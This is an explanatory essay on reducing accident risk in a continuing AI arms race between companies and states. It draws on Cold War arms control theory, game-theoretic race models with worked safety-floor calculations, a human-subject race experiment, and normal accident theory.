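# Reducing accident risk in an AI arms race that continues

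## Accidents, deliberate war and the case for managing an arms race

An arms race is a competition in which rivals, usually states, build up or improve a capability mainly because the others do. Standard examples are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the past decade, officials, researchers and journalists have applied the term to artificial intelligence (AI), where companies compete as well as governments.

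An AI arms race can do harm in two ways. One rival may deliberately attack with what it has built, or there may be an accident, such as a weapon failing, a warning system reporting missiles that do not exist, or an AI system escaping its operators' control. Some Cold War strategists concluded that enemies could make such accidents rarer while continuing to compete, and several writers have since applied the idea to AI. Because their proposal would not limit the race itself, some critics think it is too weak. Others think any restraint at all is too demanding.

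### Deliberate war, inadvertent war and accidental catastrophe

In a deliberate war, a government decides that it would rather fight than keep the peace, as Germany did when it invaded Poland in 1939. The usual remedy is deterrence, convincing the other side that attacking would do it more harm than good. In his survey *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the Columbia University political scientist Jervis traces the war of 1939 to a British policy of conciliation that failed to deter Germany.

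An inadvertent war is one that no leader wanted at the outset but that began through misjudgement or escalation. Jervis defines it slightly differently, as a war that the states could have avoided without sacrificing their core values. The usual example is 1914, though Jervis warns that the history is ambiguous and fiercely disputed. If striking first brings a large advantage and war already looks likely, even a peaceful government has a reason to attack, because it expects to be attacked otherwise. Its preparations alarm the other side, which reasons in the same way. It is hard to prove that this mechanism caused any particular war.

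It is uncertain how often wars start inadvertently. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024), a Washington think tank, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorization. But lack of authorization is a strict test of whether a war was inadvertent. The governments of 1914 ordered their own mobilizations, so a war can be officially authorized even if nobody wanted it at the start of the summer.

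An accidental catastrophe is very large harm that no decision-maker intended, caused by a technical failure, a loss of control or a false warning. It can happen without a war, as it did when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 and spread radiation across much of Europe. For AI, loss of control means that a system acts outside its operators' limits and they cannot promptly stop it.

An accident can also lead to war, but only if somebody chooses to fight. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." He concluded that preventing accidents must be combined with constraining the decisions that follow them, above all by removing the reward for haste. If a country gains nothing by striking an hour sooner, its leaders can wait for better evidence. Many false alarms have ended as near misses, events that could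 have led to catastrophe had a safeguard, a person or luck not stopped them.

### Who is racing

Two AI races are under way in December 2026. In the working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes one race between around five companies ("perhaps just two—at most a dozen") and another between the United States and China. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest public models. China trails the United States in advanced chips and model performance, but it generates more electricity, can build data centres faster and has a near monopoly on some of the rare elements the industry needs.

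The race between companies and the race between superpowers intensify each other. Ferguson quotes a May 2026 statement in which Anthropic urged American policymakers "to lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China, and a White House document that names "global AI dominance" as national strategy. Ferguson also expects that less competition between the superpowers would give the companies less reason to compete so hard with one another.

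### The argument for a floor

The case for managing the race rests on four premises and a conclusion:

1. The race will not stop soon.
2. Part of its danger comes from accidents rather than from planned attacks.
3. Accidents harm the rivals themselves, including rivals who did not cause them.
4. Some safeguards cost little relative advantage if every competitor keeps them.
5. So a governance floor, meaning minimum safety duties that every competitor keeps while the race goes on, is worth having even if nobody can end the race.

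Rivals can adopt these safeguards without trusting or liking each other. The safeguards would still be useful if the race stopped, so the case for them depends little on the forecast that it will continue. The forecast is mainly a reason not to wait for the race to stop before adopting them.

The premise about relative advantage is much weaker. Some safeguards, such as a telephone line between two capitals, cost almost nothing, but others, such as months of testing before release, slow down the competitor that adopts them.

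The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because "worth having" doesn't specify how much danger remains. Donald Brennan, who edited one of the founding books on arms control, proposed that control measures must reduce the hazards of existing policy by more than the risk they introduce. The arms control scholar Michael Krepon reprints this test in *Defining Arms Control* (2009), a post on Arms Control Wonk. A governance floor could fail the test through risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safeguard has made each risky step less dangerous. For instance, a company that trusts its monitoring might deploy a system it would otherwise have held back.

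### Arms control without disarmament

The idea that enemies might cooperate on their weapons while remaining enemies developed between about 1958 and 1962. Diplomats had worked on disarmament plans since 1945 with almost no results. Most people assumed that political tension had to ease before there could be any agreement on weapons.

Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin rejected that order of events in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). In their definition of arms control, quoted by Arms Control Wonk, the military relationship between potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". The two sides share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, in minimising the costs and risks of the competition, and in limiting the violence if war comes. Their list does not include reducing the number of weapons. Larsen and Wirtz point out in *Arms Control and Cooperative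 Security* (2009) that arms control could even lead states to agree on more weapons of a certain kind, if those weapons made a crisis more stable. Many disarmament campaigners regarded Schelling and Halperin as traitors to the cause.

This way of thinking also widened the meaning of arms control to include informal, verbal and even unilateral measures, as well as treaties with inspectors. Much of what people now propose for AI is of this lighter kind. A confidence-building measure is a notice, contact or rule of conduct between rivals that reduces misjudgement without limiting their forces. An incident channel is a standing line through which one government warns another of a serious AI accident.

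Jervis points to a conflict between arms control theory and deterrence theory that the founders never quite settled. Arms control theorists worry that reassurance will fail, while deterrence theorists worry that threats will fail. A state can in principle reassure and threaten at once, but in practice the two theories often imply opposite policies. They conflict most clearly over whether the United States should have wanted Soviet missiles to be safe from an American attack. A Soviet leader with safe missiles has less reason to fire early in a crisis. But the United States had promised to defend Western Europe, and some strategists thought this promise was credible only if the United States could destroy those missiles.

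Jervis also noted that the great advances in arms control came while Mikhail Gorbachev was liberalising the Soviet Union, and credited them more to that change than to clever proposals. This is a reason to doubt that bitter rivals will agree to deep cuts. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they will agree to warning lines and notices, which require far less of either side.

### Hockey helmets

Competitors sometimes need a rule to make them do something that is good for all of them. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) opens with the example of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, who suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick in 1969. When *Newsweek* asked why professionals still played without helmets, one player said he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't", and that nobody would mind if the league required them. Many players believed that a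 helmet would put them at a disadvantage. According to a retelling in the Taipei Times (2005), players who are free to choose skate without helmets, yet in secret ballots they almost always favour a rule that makes helmets compulsory.

Schelling worked with curves, but two symbols are enough to show the logic. Let *a* be the edge that a bare-headed player has over a player in a helmet, and let *c* be the cost of going without one, in expected injury. Between two players who make the same choice, the edge cancels out. If a share *p* of the other players wear helmets, the payoffs are:

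- without a helmet: *ap* − *c*
- with a helmet: −*a*(1 − *p*)

A player scores *a* − *c* more without a helmet than with one, whatever the others do. So if the advantage *a* outweighs the harm from injury *c*, every player goes without. They all score −*c*, whereas a rule requiring helmets would have given them all zero. With *a* = 3 and *c* = 1, a lone player without a helmet scores 2, a lone player with one scores −3, and if everybody goes without, everybody scores −1.

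Schelling was especially interested in how many players must keep a restraint together before they benefit from it, even if the rest ignore it. In this example, helmet wearers score above −1 once more than two thirds of the other players also wear helmets. With five competitors, four can therefore gain by keeping the rule even if the fifth cheats, although the cheat gains more. With two competitors, the rule must bind both. Other values of *a* and *c* would change the threshold for five, but the contrast is useful for comparing a race among a handful of companies with one between two superpowers.

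The problem is sometimes easier because each competitor would take the precaution if enough others did, and all of them are waiting. Schelling observed that organising a joint switch then solves the problem, and nobody has a reason to cheat afterwards. If each would rather cheat whatever the others do, the rule needs enforcement. AI safeguards probably include both kinds. A shared format for reporting accidents seems to need only coordination, while a long test before release seems to need enforcement.

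A bad accident may not make competitors more cautious. After seeing Green's injury, another player, Don Awrey, told *Newsweek* that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anyone said. Schelling remarked that people who watched the Bruins on television knew that Awrey did not.

The hockey analogy is limited because states have no authority above them that can impose a rule, as a league can on its players. Referees can also see who is wearing a helmet, while much AI development happens out of rivals' sight. In a footnote about weapons, Schelling pointed out that people who carry them concealed leave everyone else unsure what situation they are in, and that reliable checks could help even where nobody can ban the weapons.

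### From nuclear weapons to AI

In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling on the world to prevent an AI arms race. Geist (2016), in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, replied that the race had started long before, because AI research and defence had been connected throughout their history. Geist also thought the letter's focus on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves was too narrow, since some of the riskiest military uses of AI do neither. Geist proposed that AI researchers instead build a security culture, monitor weapons work and open "Track II" diplomacy (unofficial talks between experts from rival countries). These measures were meant to manage the race and lay the groundwork for future arms control agreements.

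Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, made a fuller case in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He accepted the American military's reasons for seeking technological superiority but argued that superiority is not the same as security. Deterrence discourages attacks but does not prevent accidents, and Danzig told Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018) that "error is as important as malevolence." Rivals also copy new technology quickly, and they may spend less on safety than the country that invented it. A lead therefore tends to increase the risk of losing control, because it speeds the spread of complicated, opaque systems.

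Danzig's report is the best support for the premise that accidents harm rivals who did not cause them. A pathogen, computer virus or AI system that escapes in one country can spread to others. Danzig concluded that the United States must help its opponents control their own technology, through agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties. But he saw no way to eliminate these risks or even to keep them from growing, and he expected little from the common reassurance that a human will stay "in the loop". The remaining goals were to make accidents somewhat less frequent and to limit the damage.

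By July 2025 Danzig's emphasis had changed. In the ChinaTalk interview *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he described a first-mover advantage that is "significant but perishable" and urged the Pentagon to "get out of bed". A country that uses AI to repair its software before others attack it is safer, so moving quickly can improve safety. But Danzig also valued being first to plant hidden weaknesses in an opponent's systems, which is hard to reconcile with helping the opponent stay in control. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, but they show how strongly competitive pressure influences even someone who has written at length about the race's accidents.

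### Is it really an arms race?

Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI was not an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which required two or more rivals to increase military spending abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Normal growth was about 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeded 10 percent and could reach 25. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of its budget. Scharre added that AI was not a weapon but a general-purpose technology, more like electricity. He preferred the term "security dilemma", in which steps that make one state safer make others less safe, prompting them to respond.

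Scharre still thought the competition was dangerous, partly because people believed it was a race. A military that expects to lose a race may cut testing short and field systems that fail. The article's main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The example is good evidence that deadlines reduce testing, but weaker evidence that rivalry does, because the programme manager blamed a funding deadline and not a foreign competitor.

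Slow bureaucracy offers no protection either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first idea to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. Scharre advised investing in testing, being open about it so that others would follow, and no longer talking about an arms race.

Some of this has changed since 2021. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced an "AI acceleration strategy" to create an "AI-first warfighting force". Ferguson quotes press reports that American forces used a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude, with the Maven targeting system in the war against Iran. Ferguson suspects that such reports exaggerate AI's contribution but is almost certain that they frighten America's adversaries.

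None of this meets Wallace's test, which concerns growth in both rivals' military spending, because a strategy announcement is not a budget and most of the investment in data centres is private. But Scharre excluded private investment because most of it did not go into weapons, and that distinction is harder to make when office workers and military planners use the same model. Under the broader definition at the start of this section, which requires only that rivals build because others do, the term "arms race" now fits. The warning about hasty deployment has also become more urgent, since American officials have made acceleration and dominance their declared policy.

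### Two rival positions

Some people reject a governance floor because they think only slowing or stopping can work. They want at least a common limit on how fast all competitors may develop the technology, and some want development to end. A 2023 TIME essay explains why AI might differ from earlier races. One side could, at least in theory, win a classic arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the advanced AI itself, in which case everyone loses by rushing. If nobody yet knows how to control a system much more capable than its makers, a requirement to test it may only reveal the problem shortly before somebody deploys it. Danzig's admission that the risks will probably keep growing fits this view.

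Doubts about the nuclear model strengthen the case for managing an arms race. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers from experts who consider traditional arms control poorly suited to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). They suggest new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

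Others hold that constraints mainly help the adversary. Leading the Future, a political action committee with money from the AI industry, argues that AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority", as Ferguson reports. President Trump gave a similar reason in May 2026 for postponing an order on voluntary reviews of new models, saying that the United States was leading China and nothing should get in the way.

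This position has respectable roots in deterrence theory, which holds that weakness invites war. Its point about trust is also reasonable. Larsen and Wirtz, who are sympathetic to arms control, call it a high-stakes gamble in which national survival depends on little more than trust and the hope that the other side will show restraint too.

The objection is most convincing against burdensome rules that bind only one side. It is less convincing against testing that makes a country's own systems work, and Scharre observed that the US National Security Commission on AI recommended faster adoption and stricter testing in the same report. Its force against a shared duty is somewhere in between, because neither side loses its relative position as long as both comply, but a government that cannot see whether its rival is complying has to assume it may be complying alone.

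## Why competitors give up safety for speed

AI developers can take more or fewer precautions, whereas a hockey player either wears a helmet or doesn't. A team that is far ahead can take more precautions without losing its lead than a team with a rival close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of this choice, which several later models of AI races extend.

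### A race between two teams

Each team has a capability *c* (its talent, money and other resources) and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's *s* is also the chance of avoiding disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

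A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds instead, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's win. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that at *e* = 0.4, a rival's win is 40% as bad as a disaster.

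Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by *d*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, because its expected payoff from winning is simply its own *s*. Whatever *s* it chooses, the laggard has two options:

- stay behind, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s*
- overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *d*, which is worth just under *s* − *d*

Overtaking is worthwhile for the laggard if *s* − *d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore raise its safety to *d*/*e* without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the winner's safety is min(1, *d*/*e*), and the risk of disaster is 1 minus that value.

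Armstrong and colleagues give only a brief argument for this formula. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reaches the same result as a special case of a broader model. It also shows that the laggard's safety is (1 − *e*) times the leader's. At those levels the leader and laggard have equal scores, so the formula assumes that the leader wins ties or is very slightly less safe than *d*/*e*.

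| Lead *d* | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, there is an 80% chance of disaster. Without a rival, the same leader would take every precaution and the risk would be zero. Neither team is reckless or mistaken about the danger, but the laggard has nothing to lose by dropping all its precautions, and the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows.

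A longer lead lowers the risk, which gives some support to Americans who want to stay well ahead of China. But it lowers the risk only if the leader uses the extra time for safety. In the model the leader always does, because it gains nothing by finishing earlier than necessary. A real company could instead use the time to build and sell a more capable product.

Lower enmity also helps. Bova and colleagues study a "Windfall Clause", under which developers promise to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes, so losing is less painful because the winner keeps less. Suppose the winner gives away half the prize, and the teams regard those donations as half as bad as a disaster. Their formula then reduces an enmity of 1 to an effective 0.67, which cuts the disaster risk in the first row of the table from 80% to 70%. But everyone would have to believe that the winner will pay, and a company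 with that much wealth and power might be able to refuse.

The formula assumes that the highest score wins for certain, that there is only one prize, and that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. It also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone and that only the winner can cause one. The teams choose once, so they cannot build a reputation or punish each other later. These assumptions are so strong that the 80% figure is useless as a forecast for any actual race. The more useful results are that risk rises when the race is closer and when rivals mind losing more.

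### Adding a floor

Armstrong and colleagues did not include a governance floor, but it is easy to add one. Suppose a rule requires both teams to choose a safety level of at least *f*. The laggard can no longer drop to zero. To overtake, it would need a safety level below *s* − *d*, and the rule forbids this as long as *s* is no higher than *f* + *d*. The leader is therefore secure if the laggard cannot legally overtake, or if it can but doesn't want to. The winner's safety becomes:

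min(1, max(*f* + *d*, *d*/*e*))

With *d* = 0.2, *e* = 1 and *f* = 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.7, so the risk falls from 80% to 30%. The leader is safer than the rule requires because, once the laggard has to stay at 0.5, the leader can again use its whole lead for extra precautions.

This also means that a floor can help even if the leader already exceeds it. In the second row of the table above, the leader, who is the likely winner, chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the laggard chooses 0.2. A shared floor of 0.3 raises the laggard to 0.3, which lets the leader go up to 0.5. A floor has an effect whenever the laggard would otherwise fall below it.

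If a rule requires only the leader to choose a safety level of at least 0.5, the laggard can win with a level just under 0.3, and the risk is about 70%. This is slightly better than having no rule, but the leader loses the race. A weaker one-sided rule can be worse than no rule. If only the leader must choose at least 0.3, the laggard wins with a level just under 0.1.

| Rule (*d* = 0.2, *e* = 1) | Winner | Disaster risk | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
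|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | Leader | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.5 for both | Leader | 30% | 0.7 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.5 for the leader only | Laggard | about 70% | 0 | about 0.3 |
| Floor of 0.3 for the leader only | Laggard | about 90% | 0 | about 0.1 |

The payoffs show who would support a shared safety floor. The leader gains a great deal from one but loses everything if the rule is one-sided, so a leading government can reasonably support a shared floor while rejecting a one-sided rule. The laggard also gains from a shared floor if enmity is even slightly below its maximum of 1. At 1, the laggard gains nothing, because it regards the leader's safe success as no better than a disaster.

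The laggard also has the stronger reason to cheat. If the leader relies on the floor and chooses 0.7, a laggard that secretly drops just below 0.5 wins the race and raises its payoff from 0 to almost 0.5. At an enmity of 0.5, cheating would gain it only about 0.15. Below an enmity of about 0.29, it would gain nothing, but the leader is then safe enough without the floor. So in this model, the floor is hardest to enforce when enmity is high, which is also when it is most needed.

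A rule that not everyone follows also works less well in a winner-takes-all race than in the hockey example, where four players out of five could gain from the rule without the fifth. If four teams keep a floor of 0.5 and enmity is at its maximum, a fifth team that ignores the rule wins whenever it is less than 0.5 behind the leader. A floor among most of the leading companies might therefore achieve little if the missing company is close to the front, though its absence does much less harm if it is far behind.

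There are two reasons to be cautious about the 30% figure. First, no regulator can order a company to have a 50% chance of avoiding disaster. Real rules require things like tests, security measures and reports, and nobody knows how much each of them adds to *s*. Second, the calculation leaves out risk compensation and any danger from speed itself, which is central to newer models such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

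### More competitors

The number of teams affects the risk even without a floor. Armstrong and colleagues assume that capabilities are random and spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. With *μ* and enmity both at 1 and all capabilities public, their formula gives an average disaster risk of 67% for two teams and 83% for five. The risk is higher with five because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability.

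Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar effect in a different model, where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed, and the risk of disaster on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes up. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Each firm would prefer that nobody reached AGI, but wants to be first if somebody will.

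Both results suggest that fewer competitors would mean less risk, which is a problem for governments that also want to prevent monopolies. But Armstrong and colleagues find at least one case where adding teams can reduce the risk, which is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners on safety. The risk falls because a weak team desperate enough to cut corners becomes less likely to win.

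### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, rivals who know more about each other are often less safe, even though fear of the unknown drives many arms races. The safest of the three situations they compare is one where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This is plausible because a company may know how many chips and researchers it has without knowing how hard the problem is.

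The ranking of the other two situations depends on the race. Two examples from their formulas, both for two teams, show the range:

| What the teams know | *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | *μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The higher *μ* is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners. The figures differ because private and public information create danger in different ways. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so disaster is likely only if all the teams are weak, since a weak team then wins. If everyone's capability is public, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, even if both are strong.

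Emery-Xu and colleagues made the model more realistic by adding luck, so a higher score improves a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. They call the strength of the link between score and winning decisiveness. When decisiveness is high, the smallest advantage settles the race, but when it is low, even a state with a clear lead may lose, so it makes little sense to give up safety for a small advantage.

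Their central finding is that learning about a rival has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because both see that the laggard is unlikely to catch up, while states that discover they are close cut their precautions sharply. The first effect is stronger in most races, so public information is usually safer than private information. Public information is more dangerous only in highly decisive races, which in their main simulation means a decisiveness above about 6, but this number has no obvious real-world equivalent.

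Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort might have brought a country no closer to a weapon. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident, and the United States spent accordingly. If AI follows this pattern, publishing capabilities would help most early in the race and do most harm near the end. It is hard to know which stage AI has reached, especially since the race may have no single end.

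Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four historical cases as illustrations:

- **Far apart, but unsure of it:** In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly.
- **Far apart, and aware of it:** Most states without nuclear weapons accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty rather than begin a race they would lose.
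- **Close, and aware of it:** After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried and put up its own satellite four months later.
- **Close, but unsure of it:** South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals.

The cases make the logic easier to follow, but they are weak evidence for it. The missile race is the biggest problem. By 1961 the United States had learned that it was ahead, with 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. According to the model, this news should have calmed the race, yet by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. South Africa is also an odd example of a close race, since it was far behind both superpowers. In all four cases, the evidence mostly concerns how hard states competed, and only indirectly how many precautions they dropped.

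Whether a wide gap between rivals calms a race depends on how hostile they are. A state that would find losing intolerable may gamble because it is far behind. In the model from *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a moderately hostile laggard avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that a wider gap increases the risk when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low.

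Openness can also help firms sustain mutual restraint, an effect that a model in which each firm chooses only once cannot capture. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms continually adjust their speed while watching each other. If the danger is great enough, they can hold back without any government forcing them to, since each knows that the other would respond to a breach. But if a firm can hide its most capable systems until release, it can build a large lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

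In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing how close the other team is makes the race more dangerous. To trust a governance floor, though, a team needs to know whether the other team is following the rule. Inspectors could in principle confirm that a company ran the required tests without publishing the scores. This probably wouldn't hide the company's progress completely, because a test for dangerous abilities inevitably reveals something about abilities in general. Still, a floor with compliance checks seems less likely to speed up a close race than full disclosure would be.

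### An experiment with human players

All these models assume that teams calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

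In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw what the other had done. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in each round. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

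At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum chance of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, players do much better if both choose Safe. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe average about 27 each at 60% and about 7 at 90%. When the maximum risk is 10%, players who always choose Unsafe average about 61, so speed and safety hardly conflict.

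But the incentive to deviate is very strong. If one player is always safe, the other can choose Unsafe once, finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, doing this carries about a 7% chance of a setback and has an expected payoff of about 103 points. Emery-Xu and colleagues would call this race highly decisive.

Earlier theory suggested that behaviour would differ at risks of 60% and 90%. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied a similar race in which players imitate successful strategies. When the prize is close and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, players as a group do better with safety once the risk exceeds about 33%, but safe behaviour spreads without regulation only above about 78%. A risk of 60% is between these thresholds, where regulation would help, and 90% is above both.

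The experiment did not support this. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two main hypotheses, and the data supported neither. Players in the 90% group were no safer than those in the 60% group, and from the second round on, both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. Players' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, did not predict how they played either. One possible explanation is that a single unsafe move is a good bet against a safe rival in both groups, so the higher maximum did little to discourage the first unsafe move.

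The researchers added the 10% group after players' behavior differed from the original predictions. This group chose Unsafe more often, about 64% of the time. The difference is modest, and the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group. In the regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics, the risk level had no statistically significant effect.

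The more interesting results come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers did not plan in advance. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with the odds multiplied by about 2.4 in one version of the analysis. This is the study's strongest finding, though the effect shrinks when the analysis accounts for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout. For players who had just chosen Safe, it drops from about 1.9 times the odds to about 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. This adjustment may also remove some real imitation, since two players who provoke each other early on will look like a risk-taking pair.

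The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis accounted for players' first moves. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. So there is some evidence that people who are losing take more risks, but the idea needs a new experiment designed to test it.

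The experiment also cannot show that competition itself makes people less safe, because every participant had a rival. A comparison group developing the same technology alone could test this. The study does show that many people choose speed even when they bear the risk themselves, and it suggests that they respond to what their rival does. If that holds in real races, visible breaches of a safety rule could spread quickly, and a rule could be easier to maintain if most competitors visibly follow it.

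AI systems are a poor substitute for human players in this game. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play it in races of two to five players. The models followed very different strategies, and some recited the rules correctly but lost track of the race. Describing the same game in a different but equivalent way could also change a model's choices. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes the prediction that more teams make the race more dangerous.

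### Applying the results to companies and states

The models and the experiment leave out some of the reasons for companies to be careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that an unsafe product can drive away customers, damage a company's reputation, and lead to lawsuits and burdensome regulation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also warns against assuming that competition always reduces safety.

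These incentives work best for harms that customers notice and courts can trace. They are weaker for AI than for many products, because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is. They are weakest for a catastrophe that mostly harms people who aren't the company's customers. A company can lose only what it owns, however much damage it does to others. The experiment leaves this problem out, because its setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk.

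The prize may also be smaller than in the models. Askell and colleagues note that the first company into a market often loses to later ones, which can copy its research and avoid its mistakes. They also doubt that AI development has a finish line. It may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which a company that falls behind this year can recover next year. In the model's terms, this would lower enmity and leave more room for safety. Competitors in a perpetual race can also repeatedly observe and respond to each other's behaviour, which makes restraint more likely than in a single contest. However, a company with a narrow lead can never slow down without risking that lead.

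The models fit states better in some respects. Governments have no customers to lose, no court can make them pay damages, and they often see a rival's success as a threat to their survival. Official talk of "dominance" can raise enmity by persuading the other side that losing would be intolerable. But a state is not a single player with one goal. In the models, each team chooses its own safety level, whereas competing companies, rather than the American government, choose the safety level of American AI systems.

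The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster is also unrealistic, because an AI system that escapes from the second-best laboratory could do serious harm long before anyone wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a version in which the loser's precautions also matter, and find that the risk goes up because each side receives less of the benefit of its own care and the side that is behind tends to be less careful. This strengthens the case for a safety floor that covers laggards. It also supports Danzig's case for helping opponents control their technology, although the help might narrow the gap between competitors.

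## Accidents caused by haste and secrecy in past weapons programmes

In real weapons programmes, people give up safety in specific ways that models of a race reduce to a number each team can lower. Managers shorten a test or let engineers repair a machine without shutting it down first. Officials hide an accident, so another team repeats it. Superiors dismiss a warning because acting on it would delay the work. In some weapons and reactors, parts also affect each other too quickly for operators to work out what is happening and stop it.

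### Normal accidents and high reliability

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) classifies technologies by two properties. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture rarely damages anything else. Perrow considered nuclear plants both complex and tightly coupled, and argued that such systems will eventually have a serious accident however careful their staff are. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

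Perrow also doubted that backup devices solve the problem, since they add complexity and encourage people to take risks. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. A rubber ring sealed a joint in its booster rocket, and a second ring backed it up. The backup made managers confident enough to launch in cold weather, but when the first ring failed, the second failed too.

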